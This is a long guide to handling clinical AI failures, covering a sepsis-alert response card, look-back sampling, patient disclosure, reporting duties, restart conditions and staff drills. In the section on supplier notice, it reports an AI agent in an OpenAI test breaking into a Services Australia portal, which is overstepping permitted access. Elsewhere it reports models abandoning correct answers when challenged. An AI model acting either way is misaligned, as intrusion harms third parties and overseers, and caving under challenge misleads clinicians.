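Even with a tool that is working properly, a single ward would go more than 24 hours without an alert about 55 times a year (1,095 × e⁻³). Over 16 wards, that is about 870 false alarms a year. Counting alerts across the whole hospital works better, since a gap of more than five hours would occur less than once a year (17,520 × e⁻¹⁰). But five hours is too long, because the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 international guidelines recommend antibiotics within one hour for patients in shock or with highly probable sepsis, and within three hours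 for many of the others.

The hospital in the specimen therefore keeps a fictitious patient in the system, with results that should set off an alert every 30 minutes. A separate program pages the site coordinator if the alert does not appear. This check detects within half an hour that the tool has stopped running, but it can't show whether the tool still recognises sepsis in real patients.

Trigger B covers part of that gap. A tool with a sensitivity of 0.85 would miss two patients in a row about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), assuming the misses are independent, while one that had failed completely would miss both every time. A tool whose sensitivity had fallen to 0.60 would miss both only 16% of the time, so the hospital still needs audits to detect a gradual decline. Trigger C is a plain contradiction that two people could agree on. Trigger D sets a limit far above the ward's usual three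 alerts a day, so staff do not have to decide what counts as erratic.

The two memory items protect patients immediately. Line 1 covers a patient who is already in danger, whatever the tool shows. Line 2 gives the nurse the exact words to say, because a vague remark that the system isn't working properly would not prompt anyone to start scoring. The work then continues while she reads the rest of the protocol.

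Line 3 puts the patients at highest risk first. If a ward has 28 patients and each score takes five minutes, the round needs 140 minutes of nursing time, or 35 minutes with four nurses. Line 9 therefore allows an hour, which leaves some time for interruptions.

Line 4 puts part of the record before its usual place at the end because switching off the alerts would clear the screen. The photograph also preserves the list of patients who had an alert. Line 5 is the most debatable because a faulty tool may still produce some correct alerts, and switching it off loses them. The specimen still includes this step because nurses who see occasional alerts may start to feel reassured again when there is no alert. A hospital with too few nurses to score everyone might reasonably leave the alerts on as an extra check.

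Lines 6 and 7 refer the decision that the ward cannot make alone to others, and the right-hand column keeps an unanswered phone from stopping the process. Line 8 is for doctors and nurses who arrive later and do not know that the alerts are off. Line 10 is for collecting what the owner will need for the look-back. Line 11 is included because hospital staff who improvised during a computer outage caused further problems at the change of shift.

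The score table is the card's only real decision point. It includes a row for a nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score, because the score can also miss sepsis. The protocol ends only after a telephone call, because alerts that resume on their own may still be wrong.

The page is dense for something people read under stress, so a hospital could move the score table to the back. Nobody has tested this card, so a ward should try any version of it in a simulation before using it.

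### Three drafting faults

These faults are easy to make when a committee turns a policy into a card. The corrections use the same sepsis tool.

| Draft | Correction |
|---|---|
| If model drift is suspected, start the incident procedure. | The last two patients treated for sepsis had no alert: start this card. |
| Relevant stakeholders should be informed and manual processes implemented. | Nurse in charge: ring 4410. <br> Each nurse: score your own patients. |
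| Ensure containment does not impact clinical workflow or patient safety. | Photograph the alert screen. <br> Switch off the alerts. |

Under the first draft, a nurse has to suspect a cause she cannot see. The corrected version replaces it with something she can check in the ward's records.

The second draft names no one, so everyone can assume someone else is doing it. It also puts two jobs in one sentence and doesn't define "manual process." Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who helped with the playbooks, makes a similar point about committees in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). He pressed for the text to mention nurses explicitly, because otherwise nobody could assume they would be included.

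The third draft is a line from the Health Sector Coordinating Council guide. It is a fair aim for the people who plan the response, but it gives a nurse no action to take. To correct it, the writer has to ask what harm switching off could cause. Staff could lose track of patients who already have an alert, and they can prevent that by taking a photograph before switching off. If the writer can't find an action that achieves the aim, the plan itself has a gap that rewording won't fix.

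## Tracing the harm, telling people and restarting the system

The ward's card stops the failure from spreading, but earlier errors may still be affecting patients. The tool's owner has to find and correct those errors, tell people what happened and decide whether to turn the tool back on. The owner has to save the evidence first, because a repair can erase information needed to find the errors.

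### Saving the evidence

The nurse's photograph shows one output. To trace the others, the owner needs four kinds of record for the whole period of the failure:

- the inputs as they stood at the time, since somebody may have corrected the chart afterwards
- the outputs as the tool produced them, since a language model may give a different answer when someone runs it again
- the version of the model, with its settings and standing instructions
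- what users did with each output, so that reviewers can separate the tool's errors from errors that people added

The vendor often holds much of this. On the first day, the owner should write to the vendor and ask it to suspend routine deletion and to copy the system before repairing it. This is especially urgent for AI scribes, because if the service deletes the recording of a consultation after a week or two, nobody can later prove what the note left out.

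Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a similar rule for providers of high-risk systems. A provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. *The EU AI Act* notes that hospitals must keep the logs they control, and Article 26 sets a minimum of six months.

### Fixing the start and the end

A look-back needs a start date and an end date. In the warfarin example, the failure began on the night of the update. It ended when the last faulty list could no longer be used, which may be later than when someone switched the tool off, because a list drafted at noon can still go home with a patient at five.

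If no update explains the failure, reviewers can search for its start date by repeatedly halving the period in which it could have begun. Suppose a fault affects 4% of a tool's 140 daily outputs and could have begun at any time in the last 90 days. Reviewers first check every output from the middle day. If the fault was present that day, the chance of finding no errors is only 0.3% (0.96¹⁴⁰), so a day without errors almost certainly means the fault began later. They then check the middle day of the remaining period, and so on. To find the date, they need to check at most seven days' outputs, or 980, instead of all 12,600.

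This works only for a recognisable fault that started suddenly and stayed. When accuracy declines slowly, the safest starting point is the last audit that found an acceptable error rate.

### A look-back over nine days

Suppose a larger hospital's tool drafts 140 medication lists a day and a faulty update goes unnoticed for nine days. The hospital then has 1,260 lists to check. At 5 minutes each, that takes 105 hours, or 15 days for one person checking lists seven hours a day.

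The hospital first audits a random sample and finds errors in 4% of the lists, which implies about 50 errors in all. But a sample gives only an estimate, and its reliability depends on its size. With *p* as the share of errors in a sample of *n* lists, one standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96**

| Errors in the sample | 95% interval for the error rate | Errors among 1,260 lists |
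|---|---|---|
| 1 of 25 | 0.7% to 19.5% | 9 to 246 |
| 4 of 100 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 20 to 124 |
| 12 of 300 | 2.3% to 6.9% | 29 to 86 |

All three samples have a 4% error rate. A manager who sees only "about 50 errors" might end the search once reviewers have found 50, but if the estimate came from a sample of 100, there could plausibly be 74 more. The estimate can help the manager decide how many people to assign to the phones, but not when to stop searching.

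The order of the review matters more to patients than its total length. If the hospital knows the cause, it can begin with a database search for every patient whose separate chart contains a drug that the list lacks. That may take minutes, but it finds only the fault that the search describes, so people still have to read the lists. The group sizes below are invented:

| Reviewed in this order | Lists | Hours of work | Finished with five reviewers |
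|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner, insulin or strong painkiller on any chart | 150 | 12.5 | After 2.5 hours |
| Other patients who take five or more medicines | 400 | 33.3 | After 9.2 hours |
| Everyone else | 710 | 59.2 | After 21 hours |

If reviewers worked in random order, a patient without warfarin might wait 21 working hours, or three days, before anyone opened the list. Within the first group, reviewers should start with the patients who went home earliest, because warfarin's effect fades over several days and these patients are the least protected.

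A reviewer who finds an error should report it at once to someone who can phone the patient. The correction also has to reach the family doctor and the pharmacy. The hospital should keep the faulty list in the record, marked as replaced, because it explains any treatment that followed from it.

The hospital may not need to read every list in the last group. If a random sample of *n* lists contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. If a random 300 of the 710 lists had no errors, the rate would probably be under 1%, or at most about four errors in the other 410. A hospital could accept four missing vitamin tablets to save 34 hours, but it should keep reading if any of those errors could be serious.

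Asking the failed tool to check its own work is unreliable. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, cite a test of ten language models on written cases. When asked "Are you sure?" without any new clinical information, the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

### Telling patients

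The first call should deal with safety by telling the patient which drug is missing, whether to take it today and where to go if she has symptoms. The caller should then apologise, explain what the hospital knows so far and give the name of someone who will ring again. In England, a legal duty of candour requires much of this when care has caused significant harm. The provider must tell the patient in person as soon as reasonably practicable, apologise and follow up in writing. Under English law, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

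Whether to mention the AI depends on what it did. Di Palma and colleagues propose that its influence matters when someone used its output as a reason to choose, exclude or prioritise an option, or to decide how urgent care was. They based this test on 21 sources, and nobody has yet validated it in practice. They designed it for shared decisions, but it transfers easily to errors. The tool in the example determined which drugs patients went on taking, so the hospital should tell them that. Most doctors would probably agree with openness in general. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 89% of the junior doctors surveyed thought clinicians should tell patients when they use AI.

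Hospitals may fear that mentioning AI will make patients angrier, and two experiments in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggest that it could. The first compared reactions to harm involving AI, a human doctor or both. According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to complain or consider legal action when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

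Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes the second experiment, which compared three ways of working. The AI either did the main task under light supervision, produced a draft for a doctor to review, or provided input that the doctor combined with their own independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital less and were less inclined to complain when the doctor had made an independent assessment.

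The experiments measured stated reactions, and an injured patient may behave differently. They also did not compare a hospital that discloses the AI's role with one that is caught hiding it. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration with doctors. After an error, that description is honest only if the doctor assessed the case independently. In the warfarin case, the hospital should say that the tool wrote the list and a doctor signed it.

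### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have publicly admitted AI errors more often than doctors have, because judges and opponents can look up the cases a lawyer cites. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018), lawyers must also promptly tell a current client about a material error, including one reasonably likely to harm the client's case.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim in New York. The claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases. When the judge ordered copies, the claimant's lawyers supplied extracts that ChatGPT had also made up, and they did not admit what had happened until a month later. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author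 of a fake opinion. He said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when the airline first questioned the cases.

The lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) responded better. Eight of the nine cases cited in their filing did not exist. They withdrew the filing, admitted the error, paid the other side's costs of responding and introduced new checks. The judge in Wyoming gave them credit for this but still fined the lawyer who had drafted the filing $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two colleagues who had signed it without checking it were fined $1,000 each.

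*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) shows why lawyers need to recheck a whole document when an error is found in it. A retired judge overseeing part of the case in California questioned two citations in a brief. The lawyers removed those two and resubmitted the brief with other AI errors still in it. The judge ordered their firms to pay about $31,100.

Admitting the error does not guarantee leniency. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), three lawyers apologised, but an Alabama judge publicly reprimanded them and removed them from the case because she thought fines had failed as a deterrent. She did not punish their firm, which had arranged a search of its other cases for similar errors.

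A lawyer who finds one invented case should therefore check every citation in the filing, then tell the court, the opponent and the client, and withdraw or correct the document. The firm should search other work produced with the same tool. It can also explain what it has changed and offer to pay the costs it has caused. These four cases are all American, and judges elsewhere may react differently, but in each it was safer to correct the whole problem early than to defend it or fix only the part that someone had noticed.

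### Whether staff report their own errors

A look-back relies on people admitting that they signed a wrong list or ignored a warning. 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* reports that ECRI, in its 2026 list of safety concerns, warns of a culture of blame that discourages such reports. AI may make this worse. In the Sydney survey, 38% of the doctors thought the clinician alone would be responsible if a patient was harmed where AI was used, and none thought the developer alone would be. A doctor who expects to take all the blame has a reason to correct a wrong list without reporting it.

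Just-culture rules are meant to remove that reason without excusing everything. They distinguish between honest mistakes, risky habits and recklessness. A doctor who made the required checks and still missed an omission should get support. If a whole ward skips the checks for lack of time, managers should coach the staff and fix the workload. Discipline is appropriate for someone who knows the tool is unsafe but switches it back on to save time.

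Aviation supplies some evidence that such rules increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most errors they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, says that reports to the country's air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The same law made reporting compulsory, so the protection alone does not explain the increase. More reports do not prove that flying became safer, but a hospital needs staff to report errors so that it knows what to search for.

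### Who has to report, and by when

Several duties may apply to one failure:

| Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| EU hospital (AI Act, Article 26) | A serious incident with a high-risk system | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
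| Provider (AI Act, Article 73) | A serious incident with a high-risk system | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Any US healthcare provider or clinician | A suspected AI error or near miss | ECRI | Voluntary |

The US reporting period starts when the hospital's medical staff become aware of the event, even if the risk office hears about it later. One reviewer would need 15 working days to check the 1,260 lists, so a hospital that waited for the look-back to finish could miss the deadline. The reporting duty covers only medical devices. Many AI scribes and drafting tools fall outside that category, so a hospital may have no federal device report to make even if a patient dies.

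Article 73 puts the main European reporting duty on the provider, which may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. If the AI is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, the article as adopted in 2024 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Manufacturers instead report injuries under the EU's medical device rules, within similar limits of 15, 10 and 2 days. Since Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, it should matter little in practice until the postponed rules for those systems take effect. *The EU AI Act* cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their duties under the Act.

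ECRI fills part of the gap in the United States. In 2026 it extended its Problem Reporting Network with a separate route for reporting AI errors. The route covers devices and other AI tools, and includes errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each case and tell the person who reported it what they found. When they identify a hazard, they notify manufacturers, providers and regulators, so a report from one hospital can lead to a vendor notice at another. ECRI stresses that hospitals must still use any reporting channels the law requires.

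Its survey of 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, suggests that many errors never reach them. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, which is striking in a group whose job is to know about errors. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people who had seen a problem may have been more likely to respond.

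### When the supplier knows first

A supplier can discover a failure long before its customers do. During an internal OpenAI test in June 2026, an AI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health insurance. Services Australia had not bought the system, but the delays that followed could happen with any AI vendor.

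The breach took place on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Nobody seems to have known about the breach for the first 54 days, and OpenAI then knew for 30 days before it told the agency. OpenAI said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

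The notice was then delayed again. According to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check on Friday afternoon. They began to validate the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

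The direct harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password. During the 30 days when OpenAI knew about this weakness, Services Australia had not been warned to fix it, and an attacker could have exploited it.

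In the medication-list example, a vendor that waited 30 days to report the problem would add 4,200 lists to the look-back, or 350 hours of work. If the hospital deleted its logs after 60 days, it would also have lost those from the first 24 days of an 84-day failure by the time it heard of the problem.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about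 another hack within 48 hours.

In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. The one on reporting is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). News reports such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) went further and announced compulsory reporting.

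Even without a law, a hospital's contract can require the vendor to give notice within, say, 24 hours of suspecting a fault that could affect patients, and to send details later. The contract should include a telephone number that someone answers at night, and the hospital should test that number before an emergency. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and staff will waste a few hours checking faults that don't exist, but that is a small loss compared with another 350.

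### Conditions for restarting

Pressure to restart builds with the backlog, so the hospital should set its conditions before any failure. A named person should confirm in writing that the tool meets all four of these:

1. Someone has found the cause and removed it, or has added a safeguard that works whatever the cause is.
2. The exact version that will go live has passed a test on the hospital's own cases.
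3. Staff know what went wrong, what has changed and what they still need to check.
4. The hospital has arranged closer monitoring for a set period.

The first condition allows a safeguard because vendors cannot always explain why a model failed. For the medication lists, the hospital could add a simple program that compares each draft with all the charts and blocks any list that omits a high-risk drug recorded in them. The program would protect patients from that omission even if nobody finds the cause. It would not catch a wrong dose, so a vendor that can't explain the failure should have to pass a wider test.

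The test should include the lists that the tool got wrong, but passing those shows only that the vendor has fixed the known cases, so the hospital also needs to test new lists. For a few days, the tool can draft lists that nobody uses while staff continue by hand and compare the two. At 140 lists a day, collecting 300 takes just over two days. If none contains an error, the error rate is probably below 1%. That could still mean one wrong list a day, so the check on high-risk drugs has to stay. Going back to an older version requires the same test, since Knight Capital's old code made its losses worse.

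All staff, including those on night shifts or leave, need to know about the restart before it happens. Otherwise some will keep working by hand while others trust the tool as they did before the failure. They also need to know who can stop the tool again. Restarting it on one ward a few days before the others limits the damage if the repair has failed.

During the monitoring period, the hospital can use a stricter audit trigger. If it normally pauses the tool at six errors in 100 outputs, it could pause at four for the first month. The lower threshold would make the hospital more likely to catch a failed repair, but it would also cause more false alarms. The period should be long enough to include the conditions in which the fault first appeared. A month covers weekends and night shifts, but if the fault arose only during the August changeover of doctors, the hospital should schedule another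 close check for the next changeover.

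## Training staff to use the protocol

Staff need four skills to use a response protocol. They have to recognise a failure, perform the first actions, do the work without the AI, and coordinate with the rest of the team. Each takes a different kind of practice:

| Skill | How staff can practise it |
|---|---|
| Recognising a failure | Compare sound and faulty outputs with the source records and get the answers straight away |
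| Performing the first actions | Carry out the memory items and find the real off switch |
| Working without the AI | Do cases unaided, while someone checks their speed and accuracy |
| Coordinating a team | Run a whole scenario with the people who would be on shift |

A lecture on the limits of AI is cheaper than any of these. It can help with the first skill by teaching staff which errors to expect, such as a drug missing from a list. That help is limited, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse with flawed recommendations. People learn the other three skills by doing them, so a lecture does not train them. A nurse may remember that she should switch off a faulty tool but not know which menu the button is in. The lecture also won't make her faster at scoring patients by hand or show that two colleagues each expect the other to make the phone call.

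Even experienced staff can know what to do and still fail to do it. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) tested six operating teams in Dresden who had resuscitation training every year. When a simulated patient's heart stopped during robotic surgery, only two teams called for help from outside the room, and only two turned on the lights.

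### Practising recognition

Because staff rarely see real AI errors at work, a trainer has to collect examples. In ten minutes, a pharmacist could check 20 AI drafts against the charts, look for the three that omit a drug, and learn immediately which ones she missed. The next batch might contain no errors, so that she doesn't learn to reject a fixed share of drafts. It is unknown whether this training improves error detection in live work.

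Pilots also stay alert between exercises by recording their altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and comparing them with the flight plan, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026). A nurse could similarly score one patient by hand each shift before looking at the tool's output.

### Varied practice prepares people for surprise

In 2018, the Dutch researchers who had surprised pilots with a stall ran a second experiment, on training. They gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour of practice in a simulated light aircraft. Every pilot flew 14 short flights, practising with an engine that lost power or a rudder that failed. Ten knew in advance what would fail and flew similar versions several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. They learned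 what the fault had been after the first flight of each pair.

Every pilot then took off from a different airport. One engine lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Of the other ten, two landed on the runway and four lost control of the aircraft.

The pilots with varied practice handled the engines better and found the events easier to understand, though they did not name the faults faster. They had been slower to identify problems during practice, so a trainer who judged the methods by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the worse one.

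Varied practice did not make pilots better at handling surprise in general. The two groups did about equally well when the speed indicator gave false readings, a failure neither had practised. The tests came straight after the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. The result suggests that a hospital should vary the fault, the patients and the time of day when staff practise the failures its protocol covers. Some exercises should contain no fault, because staff also need to practise leaving a working tool on.

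### Routines for regaining composure

Some airlines teach pilots a short routine for settling themselves after a shock. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a 2026 simulator study, found that pilots who were more startled also processed information more slowly, a problem that such a routine could address.

One routine, COOL, has four steps: calm down with a deep breath, observe the main instruments and call them out, outline the problem, and lead by making a plan. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught it to 12 airline pilots. Another 12 learned about startle and surprise but not the routine. Both groups then flew four simulated emergencies.

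The pilots with the routine made better decisions but flew worse. They met 59.6% of the criteria for good decisions, such as keeping a safe margin of height, compared with 34.4% for the other group. But they met only 54.6% of the criteria for immediate control of the aircraft, compared with 77.5%. In one emergency, loose cargo slid backwards and pushed the nose up. Recordings survived for eight of the pilots who let the nose rise too far. Five of those eight began calling out instruments before they had recovered, although the researchers had told them to fly first.

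*Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) tested a shorter version that puts flying first: aviate, breathe, check. The 13 pilots who learned it rated it more useful in the cargo emergency than earlier pilots had rated COOL, but their performance, stress and mental effort did not differ significantly from those of 12 pilots who had no routine. The experiment measured performance only by whether pilots chose a safe flap setting, so it cannot show whether the new order prevents the harm. Pilots tend to shorten such routines anyway. Halldale's *First Look* reports that airline pilots found another method too long and often skipped the steps for relaxing their muscles and taking physical distance.

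No one seems to have tested these routines on AI failures. A hospital that wants one should limit it to a single breath, taken after the memory items and before the rest of the card. A nurse who took that breath before stopping the painkiller pump would repeat the pilots' mistake.

### Drills for removing a surgical robot

The closest medical precedent is a drill for detaching a surgical robot in an emergency. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console, and the robot's arms hold instruments inside the patient. If the patient's heart stops, the team usually has to undock the robot (detach its arms) before starting chest compressions. As in an AI failure, people must stop using a machine in the middle of a task and continue without it.

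Emergency undocking happens often enough to justify practising it. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, 7 of 25 nursing staff at a Brazilian hospital had experienced one. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, surveyed a panel of 52 people, nearly all surgeons or other theatre staff. Of these, 35 had experienced an emergency undocking, but only 28 worked in a unit with a protocol.

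Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, trained 21 surgeons to respond to severe bleeding. The Dresden teams practised for a cardiac arrest. Hübler and colleagues also cite results from two other groups, led by Patki and Huser:

| Training | Time measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballas and colleagues | Injury to opening the abdomen | 139 s | 89 s, four weeks later |
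| Hübler and colleagues | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58 s | 47 s the same day, 32 s after 3 to 5 months |
| Patki's group | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 101 s | 48 s |
| Huser's group | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 71 s | 25 s |

The Dresden result is the most useful for a ward because the last drill was unannounced and the teams' members had changed. Removing the robot still took about 30 seconds, but the teams started removing it after 7 seconds instead of 19 and began compressions sooner once it was out of the way. In the last round, all six teams turned on the lights and five called for outside help. The drills seem to have improved the teams' coordination more than their handling of the robot.

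These are small before-and-after comparisons, so some of the gain may come from repeating a familiar exercise or from ordinary work between attempts. In Ballas and colleagues' study, a single expert graded the surgeons' actions and knew which attempts came after the training. The surgeons could book extra practice but none did, so hospitals should put drills on the rota.

Drills can also expose problems with the layout of a room. The review *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a team led by Zattoni that simulated the switch from robotic to open surgery 20 times and cut the time needed by 55.2%. Most errors came from doing tasks in the wrong order, and half involved either a loss of sterility or people and equipment getting in each other's way. The team clarified its roles and rearranged the operating theatre.

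Ryan and colleagues' panel agreed that the surgeon should declare the emergency aloud, and that the others should confirm aloud that they heard and stop everything non-essential. This recommendation rests on expert agreement, and nobody tested it. The panel also rejected a draft definition that said the usual sequence might not be possible, because several members thought it would permit unsafe improvisation.

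The one large gap in this precedent is that the drills give no practice at recognising a silent failure, because a monitor alerts the team when the heart stops.

### How quickly rehearsed skills fade

Resuscitation research has the best evidence on how often people need to practise. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) describes a randomised trial of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) training every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. Nurses at a Canadian hospital practised for two minutes at a time, with feedback. According to NOSM (2019), the medical school of one of the researchers, only 5% performed excellent CPR at the start. Nurses who trained monthly had better skills after a year than those who trained quarterly or yearly.

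Even very short practice sessions can prevent skills from declining. In *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance*, students who practised for six minutes a month kept or improved their skills over a year. Students without the practice became significantly worse between the ninth and twelfth months at compressing the chest deeply enough.

But monthly practice may be more than people need. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between refreshers every three and every six months. Frequent sessions also cost more and can lead people to drop out, according to the review *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*. Another review, *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, supports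 spaced practice over a single course, but many of the studies it covers were short and several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

Short, frequent training sessions seem to improve teamwork too. *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training*, a 2026 randomised trial, compared them with one full day a year. After 12 months, staff who had the short sessions performed better overall and started CPR sooner. The largest gain was in non-technical skills, which include teamwork.

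CPR is a physical skill that can be measured on a mannequin. Responding to an AI failure mostly involves checking, talking and telephoning, and these skills may fade at a different rate from CPR. But two memory items take less time to rehearse than CPR, so a hospital can start with monthly practice and make it less frequent if staff still perform well after a longer gap.

### What clinicians and Lufthansa staff propose

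In January 2026, Ong and colleagues, who include clinicians and Lufthansa flight safety staff, proposed applying several aviation practices to clinical AI. They argue that clinicians should train in simulations where the AI fails, so that they learn when to trust, question and override it. Crediting Hunter and colleagues for the idea, they suggest that hospitals could add unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI where its use has become routine. They also propose a minimum amount of work without AI. Trainees might get no access to AI until they are competent without it, because otherwise they would have no skills to fall back on.

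Ong and colleagues report no trial of these proposals, and the evidence behind them varies:

| Proposal | Closest evidence | What is borrowed by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which AI fails | Simulator training of pilots and surgical teams | That the gains carry over to AI failures |
| Unannounced breaks from AI | The unannounced last drill in Dresden | That breaks during real work are safe and useful |
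| Minimum unaided practice | Pilots' practice of flying by hand | That a quota preserves clinical skill, and how large it should be |

The colonoscopy study gives a reason to worry about lost skill, but it did not test whether unaided practice prevents the loss.

The first objection is that training takes too much staff time. Ong and colleagues note that the European Union requires pilots to complete 48 hours of simulator training every three years, or 16 hours a year. A ward with 40 staff would need 640 hours a year to match that, roughly two-fifths of a full-time post. Its staff also have many other emergencies to train for, so a hospital can justify only a fraction of those hours for AI failures.

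The second objection is that withholding a useful AI tool for practice may harm some patients. Suppose radiologists miss 5% of urgent findings without the tool and 3% with it. If they read one scan in 20 without it, they read 50 of every 1,000 urgent scans unaided and miss about one more finding than they would have with the tool. In return, they may miss fewer findings during an outage, but nobody knows how many fewer.

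A hospital can often keep its staff in practice without denying patients the benefit of AI. A radiologist can record her own reading first, then see the AI's before she signs the report. She may search less carefully if she knows the AI will check her, so she should also read some old scans without it. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good. A hospital could likewise limit surprise breaks from the AI to quiet periods with spare staff, and let anyone end a break if a patient needs the tool.

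### A one-hour session for a ward

This session uses the specimen sepsis card. Four nurses and a doctor take part, with two trainers, in an empty bay or a meeting room. They use a test copy of the record system with eight fictitious patients, so the fault can't affect real patients. A trainer answers all telephone calls, including those to 2222.

| Minutes | What the trainers do | What the team should do |
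|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Hand over the patients and say that the alerts may or may not work | Agree who is in charge |
| 5–10 | Stop all alerts without any message, after charts show that the last two patients treated for sepsis had none | Notice trigger B and fetch the card |
| 10–12 | Announce that the patient in bed 5 is drowsy and breathless | Ring 2222, say that alerts are off and start scoring by hand |
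| 12–30 | Leave the site coordinator's phone unanswered | Score the highest-risk patients first, photograph the screen, switch off the alerts, ring the deputy after five minutes and write on the board |
| 30–35 | Send in the next nurse in charge | Hand over the card and any unfinished scores |
| 35–55 | Lead the debrief | Explain what they saw and decided |
| 55–60 | Announce that another patient is very ill | Repeat the two memory items without the card |

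Three nurses need about 13 minutes to complete eight scores at five minutes each, so the round fits into the time available. If nobody has noticed the trigger by minute 10, a trainer playing a visiting doctor asks why neither sepsis patient had an alert. The exercise can then continue, but the trainers record that the team missed the trigger.

In the debrief, each person first says what they noticed and when. The trainers then read out the times, such as how long the team took to pick up the card after the trigger appeared. The most useful questions are specific, such as who thought someone else was ringing the deputy, which line of the card people read twice, and what would have gone differently at 3 a.m. with two nurses. If the red button was hard to find, the trainers should assign a named person to fix the problem by a set date.

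The next session should use a different fault, such as a flood of alerts or an alert that shows another patient's blood result. In some sessions the alerts should work normally.

### A year that includes nights and temporary staff

Training in office hours misses many of the people most likely to face a failure with little help. A schedule for this ward could look like this:

| When | Who | What | Time |
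|---|---|---|---|
| First shift on the ward | Everyone, including agency and other temporary staff | Find the card and the off switch, and say the memory items aloud | 5 minutes |
| Every month, at handover | Everyone on day and night shifts | Respond to one trigger from memory | 2 minutes |
| Every three months | Each permanent nurse | Score four patients by hand before looking at the alerts | 20 minutes |
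| Twice a year | Permanent staff, in mixed teams | The one-hour session, with a new fault | 1 hour |
| After a change to the tool or card | Everyone, at their next shift | Practise the changed step | 5 minutes |

The monthly exercise should run at every handover for a week. A nurse who works three shifts a week has a 3 in 7 chance of being on duty on any given day, but running the exercise all week reaches everyone who isn't away. The ward manager can list those who missed it and run it with them on their next shift.

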